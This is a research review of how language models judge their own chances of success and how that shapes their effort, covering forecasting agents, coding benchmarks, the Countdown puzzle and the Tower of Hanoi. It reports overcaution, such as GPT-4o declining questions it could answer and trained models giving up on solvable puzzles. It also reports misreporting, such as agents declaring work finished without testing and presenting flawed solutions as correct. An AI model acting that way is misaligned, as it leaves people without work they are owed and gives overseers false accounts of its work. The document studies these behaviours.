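FutureSearch, a company that builds research and forecasting agents, found a different kind of underconfidence in Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was asked whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York City's 2025 mayoral election. It found that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that past general elections had drawn 1.22 times as many voters as their primaries, which gives about 1.34 million. It then called the ratio unstable and put the chance of passing 1.3 million at 25%, but more than two million people voted.

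Schwarz, who describes the case, thinks the agent lost its nerve. Its 25% forecast does look too low, since its calculation supported a forecast a little above 50%. But some doubt was reasonable, because the agent's estimate was only 3% above the threshold and an ordinary error in the ratio could have put the total on either side. The huge turnout makes the 25% forecast look worse than it was.

Schwarz gives two more examples of the agent assigning a low probability to something that then happened. It gave an 8% chance that the UN Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution by the end of the year, although it had identified how the council ended up doing so. It gave a 10% chance of confirmed direct contact between the US and Venezuelan governments, although it had noted that rising tension creates pressure to talk. In his remaining example the agent was overconfident, giving an 85%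 chance of a large fall in the Argentine peso that did not happen.

The cases come from an audit in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested agents on 1,417 questions about late 2025, using a fixed archive of web pages so that no agent could look up the outcome. Expert human forecasters examined 130 of Opus 4.6's forecasts, chosen because they scored worst or did much worse than those of a stronger forecasting system, and found significant reasoning errors in 24. One of several kinds of error was reaching a good forecast and then "falling back to a more conservative prior", but the paper doesn't report how often this happened.

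Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will give low forecasts for some events that happen, and a search through its worst results will find them. Opus 4.6's calibration error over all the questions was 0.005. If that is the usual mean squared gap between forecasts and frequencies, the typical gap was about 7 percentage points, so any general underconfidence was probably small. Schwarz also calls the examples rare.

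In 38% of the stronger system's explanations, thinking about how its forecast might turn out wrong was among the three most prominent features, compared with 9.5% for Opus 4.6. So more self-belief did not distinguish the stronger system either, and it seems to have gained from looking harder for its own mistakes.

These forecasts also concern events in the world, not the agent's chance of success at a task. The agent discounted its conclusion after it had done its research, so the cases show no loss of effort. They do show that a model can reach a good argument and fail to rely on it, which would matter for the loop if this happened halfway through a longer task.

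### Underconfidence in larger studies

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of eleven models from 2024 and 2025, found milder underconfidence. The models were overconfident on average but underconfident on the easier question sets, including science trivia and reading comprehension. The only exception on the easier sets was the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B. This pattern can occur without any special lack of self-belief. If confidence follows difficulty only loosely, it will fall too little on hard questions and rise too little on easy ones.

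This is the reverse of what Claude did in the multiplication test, where its confidence fell sharply as the problems grew. The two results fit together better if we define easy tasks by success rate, since even the fourteen-digit problem was then easy once Claude had to finish. But loose tracking of difficulty can't explain an error as large as 99 points. Mild underconfidence on easy questions is also unlikely to make a model quit, because its confidence can still be high. And Michael and colleagues collected confidence along with the answers, mostly after step-by-step reasoning, so their figures do not show what the models expected before they started.

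*Shoreline*, an anonymous and undated benchmark, provides weak evidence, based on 20 trials, that the multiplication result extends to another model. It appears to give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a claimed depth of 2.1 in multiplication and a verified depth of 11.0. Claimed depth combines difficulty with the model's confidence, while verified depth combines difficulty with its success.

Most evidence on models' confidence before an attempt counts against this view. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chances on command-line tasks before they took any action, and every model was overconfident. The models could still have underestimated how often they would succeed at full effort, but that remains a guess until someone records a model's confidence on such tasks and then requires it to work through each one.

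## The view that overconfidence is the larger problem

If models overrate themselves more often than they underrate themselves, they should usually fail by persisting with work they cannot do or by submitting incorrect work. Most of the relevant measurements come from models released in 2024 and 2025, which newer systems have since replaced, so the results are partly out of date.

### Predictions before an attempt

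*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports three experiments on models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, the newest being GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first used 1,140 short Python programming tasks. For each task, the researchers asked the model how likely it was to succeed in a single attempt, telling it not to solve the task yet. In a separate run, they had it attempt the task. Every model was overconfident, predicting a higher success rate than it achieved, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Overconfidence shrank steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

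The researchers switched off reasoning in the models that had it, because a model could otherwise have solved the task in its hidden reasoning before predicting whether it would succeed. The observed success rate therefore measures performance at very low effort. The question didn't tell the model that it would have no room to think, so some predictions that look overconfident may be fair estimates of what it could do with more effort.

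In the second experiment, the model played a software contractor who received nine job offers in a row. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one lost $1, and declining cost nothing. If the chance of success is p, accepting a job earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average, so a contractor who cares only about average profit should accept when p is above 0.5. Half the jobs came from tasks that all the tested models had solved before, and half from tasks they had all failed. A contractor who accepted every job would break even on average, and one who knew in advance which jobs would succeed could average 50 cents per offer.

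After each accepted job, the model learned whether its program had worked, and the record stayed in the conversation. GPT 4.1 hardly lowered its confidence and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, accepting about half the jobs by the fifth offer, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also earned much more as they gained experience. But every model's average estimate of its chances of success stayed above 50%.

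Failures in the conversation did change some models' choices, which is a necessary step in the self-reinforcing loop. Here the change was an improvement, because half the jobs were beyond the models' ability. The instructions also encouraged this change by telling the model to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. A model that became too cautious would have had no way to find out, because it never learned how a declined job would have gone.

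Claude Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell much further than its stated confidence. The researchers attribute this to risk aversion, meaning the models acted as if losing a dollar mattered more than gaining one. A model can therefore overrate its chances of success and still turn down work it could do.

In the third experiment, models attempted 499 repairs to real software, with up to 70 tool calls each, and gave a new estimate after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they eventually solved, but it also rose slowly on tasks they failed. Under the loop, trouble during a task should lower confidence instead. However, the models may have solved fewer tasks than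 they could have. The instructions asked them to try their best, but also said that the researchers were judging the accuracy of the estimates and not success at the repairs.

### Attempts at problems beyond a model's reach

In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied persistence in five open models from 2025 using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The puzzles had three to eight numbers. Without special instructions the models almost never gave up, even though Qwen3-8B, the smallest, got more than 65% of the hardest puzzles wrong. An instruction encouraging them to admit defeat made some give up more often, but over 80% of the futile attempts on the hardest puzzles still occurred.

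In 57% to 68% of the futile attempts, depending on difficulty, the model presented a neat solution with an error, such as using a number twice. In another 30% to 40%, it kept proposing new combinations without end.

Guan and colleagues compared the two kinds of error by sampling several responses per puzzle from Qwen3-32B and counting a puzzle as solvable if more than half were correct. The model answered a puzzle it could not solve by this standard in 20% of cases, and gave up on a solvable one in 3.4%. These figures presumably come from runs with the instruction to admit defeat, since the models almost never gave up without it. The overconfident attempts used two to three times as many tokens as proper refusals.

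This six-to-one ratio strongly supports the view that overconfidence is the larger problem, but it depends on where the researchers set the threshold for overconfidence. They count an attempt as overconfident if the model solves that puzzle 40% of the time, but a Countdown answer is easy to check, so a puzzle with those odds may well be worth attempting. The ratio also relies on observed success rates, so a puzzle counts as out of reach if the model could solve it by a better method but rarely tries that method.

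### Training a model to stop

Guan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training contributes to the problem. Reinforcement learning often rewards a right answer and treats giving up the same as a wrong answer, so the model loses nothing by guessing. When they trained Qwen3-8B this way, it gave up on only 0.33% of the puzzles.

Their alternative, called CaRL, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for giving up and −1 for a wrong answer. The expected reward for answering is again 2p − 1, so giving up has the higher expected reward whenever p is below 0.5. Models rarely give up by themselves, so CaRL also creates examples of giving up from failed attempts. It keeps the reasoning, replaces the final answer with an apology and a summary of what the model tried, and gives the new version a reward of 0. Training therefore favors stopping over the wrong answer the model gave.

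CaRL made the models give up far more often:

| Model and puzzle | Correct before | Correct after | Gave up before | Gave up after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Countdown | 59.7% | 61.0% | 13.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, Sudoku | 46.9% | 46.3% | 10.6% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, Countdown | 63.3% | 67.3% | 7.9% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, Sudoku | 50.8% | 44.9% | 18.6% | 38.9% |

The training used only Countdown. Qwen3-8B then wrote 16% fewer tokens on competition mathematics questions and lost 0.8 points of accuracy, and it wrote 25% fewer on graduate-level science questions and lost 1.5 points. So much of what the smaller model stopped writing had added little to its accuracy. The larger model lost almost six points on Sudoku, and it may have given up on some puzzles it could solve. Ordinary reinforcement learning also brought Qwen3-8B to 64.1% on Countdown, three points above CaRL, so learning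 when to stop may have led the model to miss some problems it would otherwise have solved.

The researchers also tried a simpler method, fine-tuning the models on a fixed collection of correct solutions and refusals that did not include Sudoku. Qwen3-8B had solved 47% of the Sudoku puzzles before this training, but afterwards it gave up on 95% of them and solved none. An evaluator who saw only the later score might conclude that the model could not do Sudoku. The fine-tuning may have damaged that ability, but the evaluator would have to require the model to attempt the puzzles to find out how much was left.

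One of the paper's own examples of good stopping is a mistake. The puzzle is to make 151 from 99, 68, 52, 37, 65, 8, 90 and 44. The CaRL-trained model reached 89, apologised and stopped, which Guan and colleagues call appropriate. But they also print a solution:

(65 + 90) + (44 − 8 × (52 + 37)) / (99 + 68) = 155 − 4 = 151.

The attempts shown from the trained model use only addition and subtraction, which cannot produce 151 from these numbers. A different method would have helped more than persistence. The model may never have found the solution, but its failure wasn't evidence that none existed.

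CaRL could also create the loop. It teaches a model to stop on puzzles it currently fails more than half the time, whatever the reason for the failures. If poor effort caused them, the training would turn it into a habit of giving up.

### Repeating failed actions

An agent can also persist by repeating the same useless actions. *TIDE* (2026) measures this with a "loop ratio", the share of all actions that belong to immediate repeats of the same cycle. A cycle is a series of actions that returns the environment to the state it started in, or a single action that changes nothing. A single pass through a cycle doesn't count as looping, because it may be useful exploration.

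In FrozenLake, a game where the agent must cross a grid without falling into holes, loops made up 63.3% of Mistral-7B's actions and 32.0% of Qwen3-4B's. For the largest models, DeepSeek and Gemini, the share was at most 1% in all five environments. Size alone did not prevent looping, since a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters looped slightly more in FrozenLake than the one with 4 billion.

*TIDE* attributes most loops to overconfidence, because the models' choices of action had lower entropy during loops than elsewhere, meaning that the models put more of their probability on a few actions. But a model can be likely to choose an action without rating it likely to work. It might repeat a move because the same move already fills the recent text, even if it would put the move's chance of success near zero when asked.

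Poor perception can also cause loops. Among agents that operate a computer through its screen, clicks made up about half of the looping actions in most of the systems tested, a sign, according to the paper, that the agents had trouble clicking the right spot. Measuring effort by counting turns has a weakness here, because an agent that clicks beside a button thirty times scores high.

### How overconfidence can cut work short

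Overconfidence can also make a model do less. Suppose an agent has finished a draft and believes it is correct with probability q. A correct draft scores 1 point, and checking subtracts 0.05 points but fixes half of all wrong drafts. The agent expects a check to raise its chance of success by (1 − q)/2, so it checks only if q is below 0.9. An agent that puts q at 0.95 submits the draft without checking. If such drafts are actually correct 40% of the time, checking would have raised its success rate to 70%.

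An agent can stop early because it wrongly thinks it has succeeded, so too much encouragement could replace one cause of low effort with another.

Overconfidence may have cut short many of the runs in *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025). The benchmark gave coding agents 104 tasks, each to build a complete Python library from a written specification and an empty folder, with no limit on the number of turns. Even the best agents passed only about 40% of the tests on average. The benchmark classes a run as "early termination (overconfidence)" if the agent declared the work finished in fewer than 100 turns. Qwen3-235B in its thinking mode did this on 49.0% of tasks. It made about 30 tool calls per task, compared with 86 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and never used the planning tool. The researchers suggest that it relied on its own reasoning to judge the code correct, so it did not run the tests that would have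 shown otherwise.

GPT-5 had similarly short runs, averaging 78 turns to Qwen's 70, but it usually stopped for another reason. It declared the work finished early on 13.4% of tasks and never declared it finished on 84.5%, often because it had paused to ask whether it should proceed when nobody was there to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 181 turns and never declared the work finished early.

The researchers labeled the agents overconfident based only on the number of turns. They did not ask the agents how likely their libraries were to pass, and an agent that expected to fail could also have declared the work finished. A run of 90 turns may also be complete, especially for a small library. Still, when the researchers capped the number of turns, scores rose steadily as they raised the cap from 50 to 200, so some short runs probably did fail because they ended early. To find out which error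 shortened a run, a tester could ask the agent for its probability of success just before it stops. If the agent answered 95%, the remedy would be to require tests, and if it answered 5%, the remedy would be to require an attempt.

### How the question changes stated confidence

Some of the measured overconfidence depends on how researchers ask models for their confidence. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, asked three models from 2024 to estimate how many of ten multiple-choice questions they could get right. In one condition, the model also answered the questions in the same prompt. In the other, called Answer-Free Confidence Estimation, it gave only the estimate, and the researchers collected its answers separately.

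Asking for confidence separately from answers lowered the stated confidence and brought it closer to the observed success rate. The average gap fell from 38.7 to 13.8 points for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 17.9 to 13.2 for GPT-4o. These averages are calculated from the results for each subject, and the paper's summary column appears to swap the two models. Studies that collect confidence together with answers may therefore find more overconfidence than a model would show if asked before starting work.

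On easy questions, the separate estimate could be too low. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 89.3% of the college biology questions correctly, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 17.1 points. Since confidence cannot exceed 100%, overconfidence could account for at most 10.7 of those points, and the rest must be underconfidence.

Xu and colleagues also had the models answer in different roles. The models stated lower confidence as a "layman" and higher confidence as an "expert", but their accuracy stayed about the same. This is only weak evidence against the idea that stated confidence drives performance, because multiple-choice questions leave little room for extra effort.

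On a questionnaire designed for people, however, models seem to lack confidence. Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, gave ten models the General Self-Efficacy Scale, which asks for a rating from 1 to 4 on each of ten statements about coping with problems. The models' totals averaged between 23 and 25 in the four test conditions, below the human average of 29.55. Yet every model correctly answered all the mathematics and common-sense questions the researchers set.

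These low scores are poor evidence of underconfidence. The models rated themselves lowest on a statement about getting what they want when someone opposes them, which a model trained to be cooperative might reject regardless of its abilities. Low scores also tended to come with explanations that played down any likeness to a person. One Qwen3 model scored the minimum of 10 when it had no task and 30 after the mathematics questions. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the scale does not provide calibrated estimates of performance.

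The researchers also asked follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?". Models that changed their ratings mostly lowered them, by an average total of 1.3 points, which the researchers interpreted as mild overconfidence in the first answers. But asking "Are you sure?" suggests doubt. Gemma 3 27B lowered its rating from 21 to 10 after three follow-ups without having failed at anything in between, so it may simply have been deferring to the questioner.

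### How underconfidence can survive these findings

Those who think models underrate themselves can reasonably reply that a model may be overconfident on average and still badly underconfident on particular tasks. Suppose a model faces 100 tasks. It gives itself an 80% chance on each of 90 tasks, works through all 90, and solves 45. It gives itself a 5% chance on each of the other ten and quits, though with full effort it would have solved nine. Its average confidence is 72.5% and its observed success rate is 45%, so comparing these averages would show it to be overconfident by 27.5 points.

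Part of that gap comes from the model quitting ten of the tasks. Its full-effort success rate is 54%, which reduces the gap to 18.5 points. The model is still overconfident on average, but on the ten tasks it abandoned, its confidence is 85 points too low. An ordinary calibration test would not detect this underconfidence, which is similar to Claude's in the multiplication experiment.

Which error is the larger problem depends on what one needs from the model. The 45 confident failures are a bigger risk to someone who relies on its answers than the nine tasks it could have solved but never attempted. But if the model did its best on the 45 failures, the score already records them correctly, and an evaluator measuring its capability should be more concerned about the nine abandoned tasks, which make the estimate too low.

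## The view that falling effort marks a real limit, and the Tower of Hanoi dispute

A model that gives up on a task misses a success only if it could have solved the task. Those who see falling effort as a sign of a real limit think the model usually had no working method left. The best-known evidence comes from an Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), which gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. Beyond a certain size, the models failed and also thought less. The researchers later revised the study to answer critics.

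### The Apple experiments

The most disputed puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi. It starts with disks stacked on the first of three pegs, from the largest at the bottom to the smallest at the top. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to the third peg, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n disks need at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Five disks need 31, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

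Shojaee and colleagues used three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The researchers took 25 samples per model at each size and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens per answer. They also ran OpenAI's o3-mini at medium and high effort. A simulator checked each move, and one illegal move made the whole attempt a failure.

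Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, then dropped to near zero at a size that depended on the model. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Thinking tokens rose with puzzle size until about the same point and then fell, although most answers were far below the token limit. This decline in tokens was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues interpret the decline as "a fundamental scaling limitation" in how reasoning models think.

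Two further results support their interpretation. When the researchers put a solution algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. The models also made illegal moves early in their solutions, whereas a model that had simply stopped would have left a short list of legal moves. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 (the paper gives both figures). With ten disks, it came around move 100 of 1,023.

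But the first result fits poorly with the idea that the models had run out of methods, because the prompt gave them one and they still failed to carry it out. Early mistakes are also ambiguous, since a model that thinks less may make mistakes sooner. The models still failed on the largest puzzles when given more attempts within the same token budgets, but extra attempts increase the total work without making any single attempt longer or more careful.

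The experiments measured effort and success but not confidence, so they can't show that a low expectation of success caused the drop in effort, the first step in the self-reinforcing loop.

### Lawsen's reply and the token arithmetic

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written mostly by Claude Opus, replied the same month. It argued that the models were avoiding long answers rather than failing to reason. In a replication posted online, a model working on the Tower of Hanoi wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A simulator that only checks for a complete solution would score this as a failure.

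Lawsen also found that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people had no solution, yet the study had counted models as failing them. In their revision, Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles and noted that most models had already failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Another objection is that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a valid one, but the simulator accepted any valid solution. Some models may therefore have spent their effort on a requirement that didn't affect their score.

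Whether the length of the answer can explain the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi is a matter of arithmetic. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens to write, which gives the following lengths for a complete list:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of the 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
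| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |

The token limit makes thirteen disks impossible, and Shojaee and colleagues removed all sizes above twelve in their revision. The limit may also have affected results at twelve disks, because the prompt told models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their thinking. Writing the list once in the thinking and once in the answer would take 81,900 tokens, which exceeds the limit. But the limit can't explain failure at eight disks, where a model could write the list 25 times before reaching it.

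In an earlier version of the reply, Lawsen assumed that models write out the full list of moves so far after every move. Eight disks would then take about 326,000 tokens, and the limit would explain the collapse. Readers pointed out that models don't do this, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. In the corrected reply, Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models may misjudge how much they can write.

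This would be underconfidence about the length of the answer rather than the difficulty of the puzzle. A model might give up on eight disks because it wrongly expects the list not to fit. Researchers could test this by telling the model its token limit and how many tokens the list needs. The quotation about stopping is weak evidence for this explanation, because it shows only that one model stopped and what reason it gave.

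Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did so with "very high accuracy", using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen notes in a footnote that there was not enough money to run the trials needed for strong statistics. Writing the program is also a different task from carrying out 32,767 moves. Shojaee and colleagues point out that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model may be able to recall one without working through the puzzle.

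The program test and Apple's test with the algorithm in the prompt are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests, because the models had a correct method available in both. The remaining dispute is whether they couldn't carry it out over hundreds of moves or didn't try hard enough.

### Asking for a few moves at a time

If models fail because they avoid long answers, they should do better when each answer is short. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a fixed number of moves per request and started each new request from the position the model had reached. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks.

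The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Even ten failures in ten trials would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, so the result doesn't prove the model could never succeed. But it counts against the idea that long answers were the main obstacle.

Tokens per request also fell once the puzzle was too large for the model to solve. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues take this as a sign that the model implicitly recognised the task was beyond it. Another possible explanation is that later requests in a puzzle need more thinking than early ones, so runs that end early average fewer tokens per request without any change in effort.

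The researchers also had two copies of the model take turns. This pair did worse and began to struggle at four disks, but its token use stayed high on the larger puzzles. In most trials, the two copies made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the agents judged the puzzle solvable. But they infer this from token use and never asked the models for their confidence, so by the same reasoning an agent would count as confident whenever it repeated itself.

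River Crossing gave a very different result. When the researchers used only solvable cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves. It also easily solved the cases with a two-person boat, although the models Apple tested had mostly failed with three pairs in such a boat. The hardest cases had four or five pairs and a boat for three, because very few sequences of crossings work. The model used the most tokens on these cases and solved them least often. Even a single model, therefore, does not always reduce its effort when a problem is hard.

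### What a falling token count can mean

Suppose a model writes 15,000 thinking tokens for seven disks and solves the puzzle, then writes 8,000 for nine disks and fails. It may have recognised that it had no reliable way to solve the larger puzzle, or it may have stopped early on a puzzle it could have solved with another 10,000 tokens. It may also have cut its reasoning short because the answer would be long, or skipped the working and written a familiar-looking list of moves. Any of these would produce the same drop in tokens, so we can't tell from the count which explanation is right.

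The multiplication experiment showed that Claude could solve the problems it had abandoned by requiring it to finish them. Neither Apple's experiments nor the replication required models to think for longer on the puzzles where their thinking had shortened. The closest test was o3-mini's high effort setting, where accuracy also collapsed. But thinking shortened at that setting too, so it didn't ensure that the model worked harder on those puzzles.

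In some failed attempts, the models clearly did not give up. Shojaee and colleagues examined the solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered in its thinking. On easy puzzles, it often found the right answer early and then kept exploring wrong ones. On the hardest puzzles, it often settled on a wrong answer early and used its remaining tokens without correcting it. This looks more like the persistence Guan and colleagues saw in the Countdown game than a loss of confidence.

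Token counts are even less useful for comparing the abilities of different models. In *TuringSpace* (2026), a test using interactive CAPTCHAs, GPT-6 Astra was the strongest of ten models and used 319 thinking tokens per attempt. Kimi K3 used 24,015 and solved 32% of the tasks.

### How accuracy can collapse without a loss of effort

Accuracy can collapse suddenly on long puzzles even if the model works equally hard on every move. If each move is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of getting all L moves right is p^L. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so with p = 0.999, a model would solve eight disks 77% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time and twelve disks 2% of the time.

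In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. They again found sharp drops in accuracy, often of more than 50%, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. They argue that a model carrying out a real algorithm should get worse gradually, and that an abrupt drop suggests pattern matching. But their paper also gives the formula p^L for the Tower of Hanoi, which produces a steep drop even when the method never changes, as the figures above show. They also place each model's threshold where its accuracy falls fastest. Any accuracy curve that falls has such a point, so finding one doesn't show that reasoning has broken down.

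But a constant error rate per move doesn't explain all of Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. If that means 95% accuracy, the same error rate would give it 66% with eight disks, far above what it achieved. Its individual moves must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a mechanism. A language model uses attention to pick out the earlier tokens that matter for the next one. If attention is slightly inaccurate, small errors build up over a long text. In a list made of a few repeated symbols, the errors tend to point the same way, so they add up instead of cancelling. The model writes a wrong token once the total error crosses a threshold. Raju and Netrapalli derive a formula for accuracy with two adjustable numbers, r for the noise per token and q for the number of directions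 in which errors can plausibly go. When q is 2, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r c²)),

where c is the length of the task. If we choose r so that accuracy is 95% for the 31 moves of five disks, it falls to 52% with six disks, 16% with seven and 4% with eight. These figures illustrate the formula and are not fitted to Apple's data, but they show how quickly accuracy can collapse without any change in method or effort.

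Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi, with about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The formula fitted most of the results well, although some deviated from it systematically and it failed completely in one case. It is also consistent with the result of a check by Shojaee and colleagues, who had DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable next token so that random choices could not cause a mistake. The model did slightly worse, failing at eight disks, where it had previously solved 18%. This makes sense if the most probable token itself becomes wrong.

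On this account, models have a real limit on how reliably they can carry out a long task in one answer. This doesn't imply that they lack a method. The account also doesn't explain why thinking tokens fell, since the formula has no term for effort.

### A million moves without an error

If the problem is accumulated error, dividing the work into short pieces and correcting each one should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this approach to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They ran it with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not write thinking tokens.

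For every move, a program gave the model a general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position. The program discarded replies over 750 tokens long or in the wrong format. It repeated the request until one reply had appeared three more times than any other, then made that move and started a new request.

If each reply is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins a contest with a lead of k votes with probability

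p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

The researchers measured an error rate of about one in a thousand for short replies. At that rate, using a single reply per move would almost certainly lead to an error somewhere in a million moves. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance of a perfect run to about 99.9%, assuming that errors are independent. They were not quite independent in practice, and one move took 18 rounds of voting.

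Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks. So for a model that sees only the current position, the moves of a large puzzle are no harder than those of a small one. Thinking longer about a single move did not make the answer more reliable. Once a reply passed about 700 tokens, it was wrong roughly 10% of the time, because the model had often become confused.

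This shows that eight disks is not a fixed limit for language models. The program resembles a required attempt, because the model can't decide to stop. But it also supplies a strategy, tracks the position and corrects mistakes, so its success doesn't show what the model would achieve alone if it worked as hard as it could. This help probably explains why the small model went so much further than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also worked in short stages but had no voting to correct its mistakes.

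### Moves that a model keeps getting wrong

Voting fails when the wrong answer is more likely than the right one. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found this in Checker Jumping, using newer models that included GPT-5.2. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to twelve disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every move, low enough for voting to work. In large Checker Jumping puzzles, it made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. On those moves, asking for more votes makes the result worse. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time, it wins 23% of the time when the vote requires a lead of three, but only 2% of the time when it requires a lead of ten.

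On its hardest moves, o4-mini often lost a checker when copying a long row of identical red ones, and GPT-5.2 often added an extra blue one. Both models had the strategy in their prompt and were not giving up. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might prevent these mistakes, but they did not test this.

They handled the hard moves by having the model write the next eight moves whenever the votes disagreed. They started some of these sequences one move earlier and combined the predictions. A model that got a move wrong when it started there could often get it right after writing the preceding moves. With twelve checkers of each colour, this method raised o4-mini's success rate from 16% to 56%. With thirteen, where voting alone failed, it reached 76%, using about 7 million tokens per solution instead of 1.5 million. GPT-5.2 solved puzzles with seventeen checkers of each colour,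 which take 323 moves, in 80% of runs. The models Apple tested had collapsed at four of each colour, which take 24 moves.

Pushkin and Abbé also let the model decide how many moves to write in each request. On large puzzles, GPT-5.2 did better this way than when it wrote one move per request. Stopping early did no harm here, because the next request continued from where the model had stopped.

These results still don't show how the models perform at full effort, because the researchers ran both o4-mini and GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort. Some of the hard moves might become easy at a higher setting. Different models also failed on largely different moves, so the difficulty did not come from the puzzle alone.

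## What makes a model try less

In the multiplication experiment, low confidence and quitting were correlated, but the size of the numbers could explain both. If something other than low confidence makes a model try less, encouragement won't help, and the remedy may be a different training reward, a shorter prompt or clearer instructions.

### What a causal test needs

To test whether low confidence reduces effort, an experimenter has to change a model's confidence, keep the task the same and measure how much work the model does. For example, the experimenter could run a model on the same 200 mathematics problems with its confidence normal, raised and lowered. If confidence controls effort, the model should think less, check less or quit more often when its confidence is lower. The experimenter also has to confirm that confidence changed, because otherwise finding no difference in effort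 wouldn't show that confidence has no effect.

Changing a model's confidence without changing anything else is hard. Telling a model that another copy solved a problem, as in the multiplication experiment, also tells it that the problem has a solution. Falsely telling it that it failed a practice round may lead it to change its method. Altering the model's internal activity gives it no such information, but could disturb other things. A tester can check for that by making an equally large change in a random direction.

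Lower confidence can also increase effort. Suppose a model estimates that its draft answer is right with probability q, and that more work would raise this to r. More work is worthwhile only if the gain, r − q, is large enough to justify the effort. The gain is small when q is near 1, because the draft is probably right already, and when r is near 0, because more work is unlikely to produce a right answer. A model should therefore work hardest between these extremes. The self-reinforcing loop concerns models that estimate r to be near 0, so finding that a doubtful model rechecks its draft would not refute the loop.

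### Changing confidence inside a model

An experiment that altered a model's internal activity gives some causal support to the first step of the loop. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied when models decline to answer. They asked 1,000 four-option factual questions and measured the probability a model gave its chosen option. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, declining to answer.

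OpenAI's GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first run was a far better predictor of which ones it declined than their difficulty, measured by how often it answered them correctly over 20 runs. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or decline.

GPT-4o lost many correct answers by declining questions. It got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer and 30.0% when it could decline. If it was about equally accurate in both runs on the questions it chose to answer, it would have got about 60% of the declined questions right. But the prompt encouraged caution, telling the model that it was "better to be safe than sorry" and that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one.

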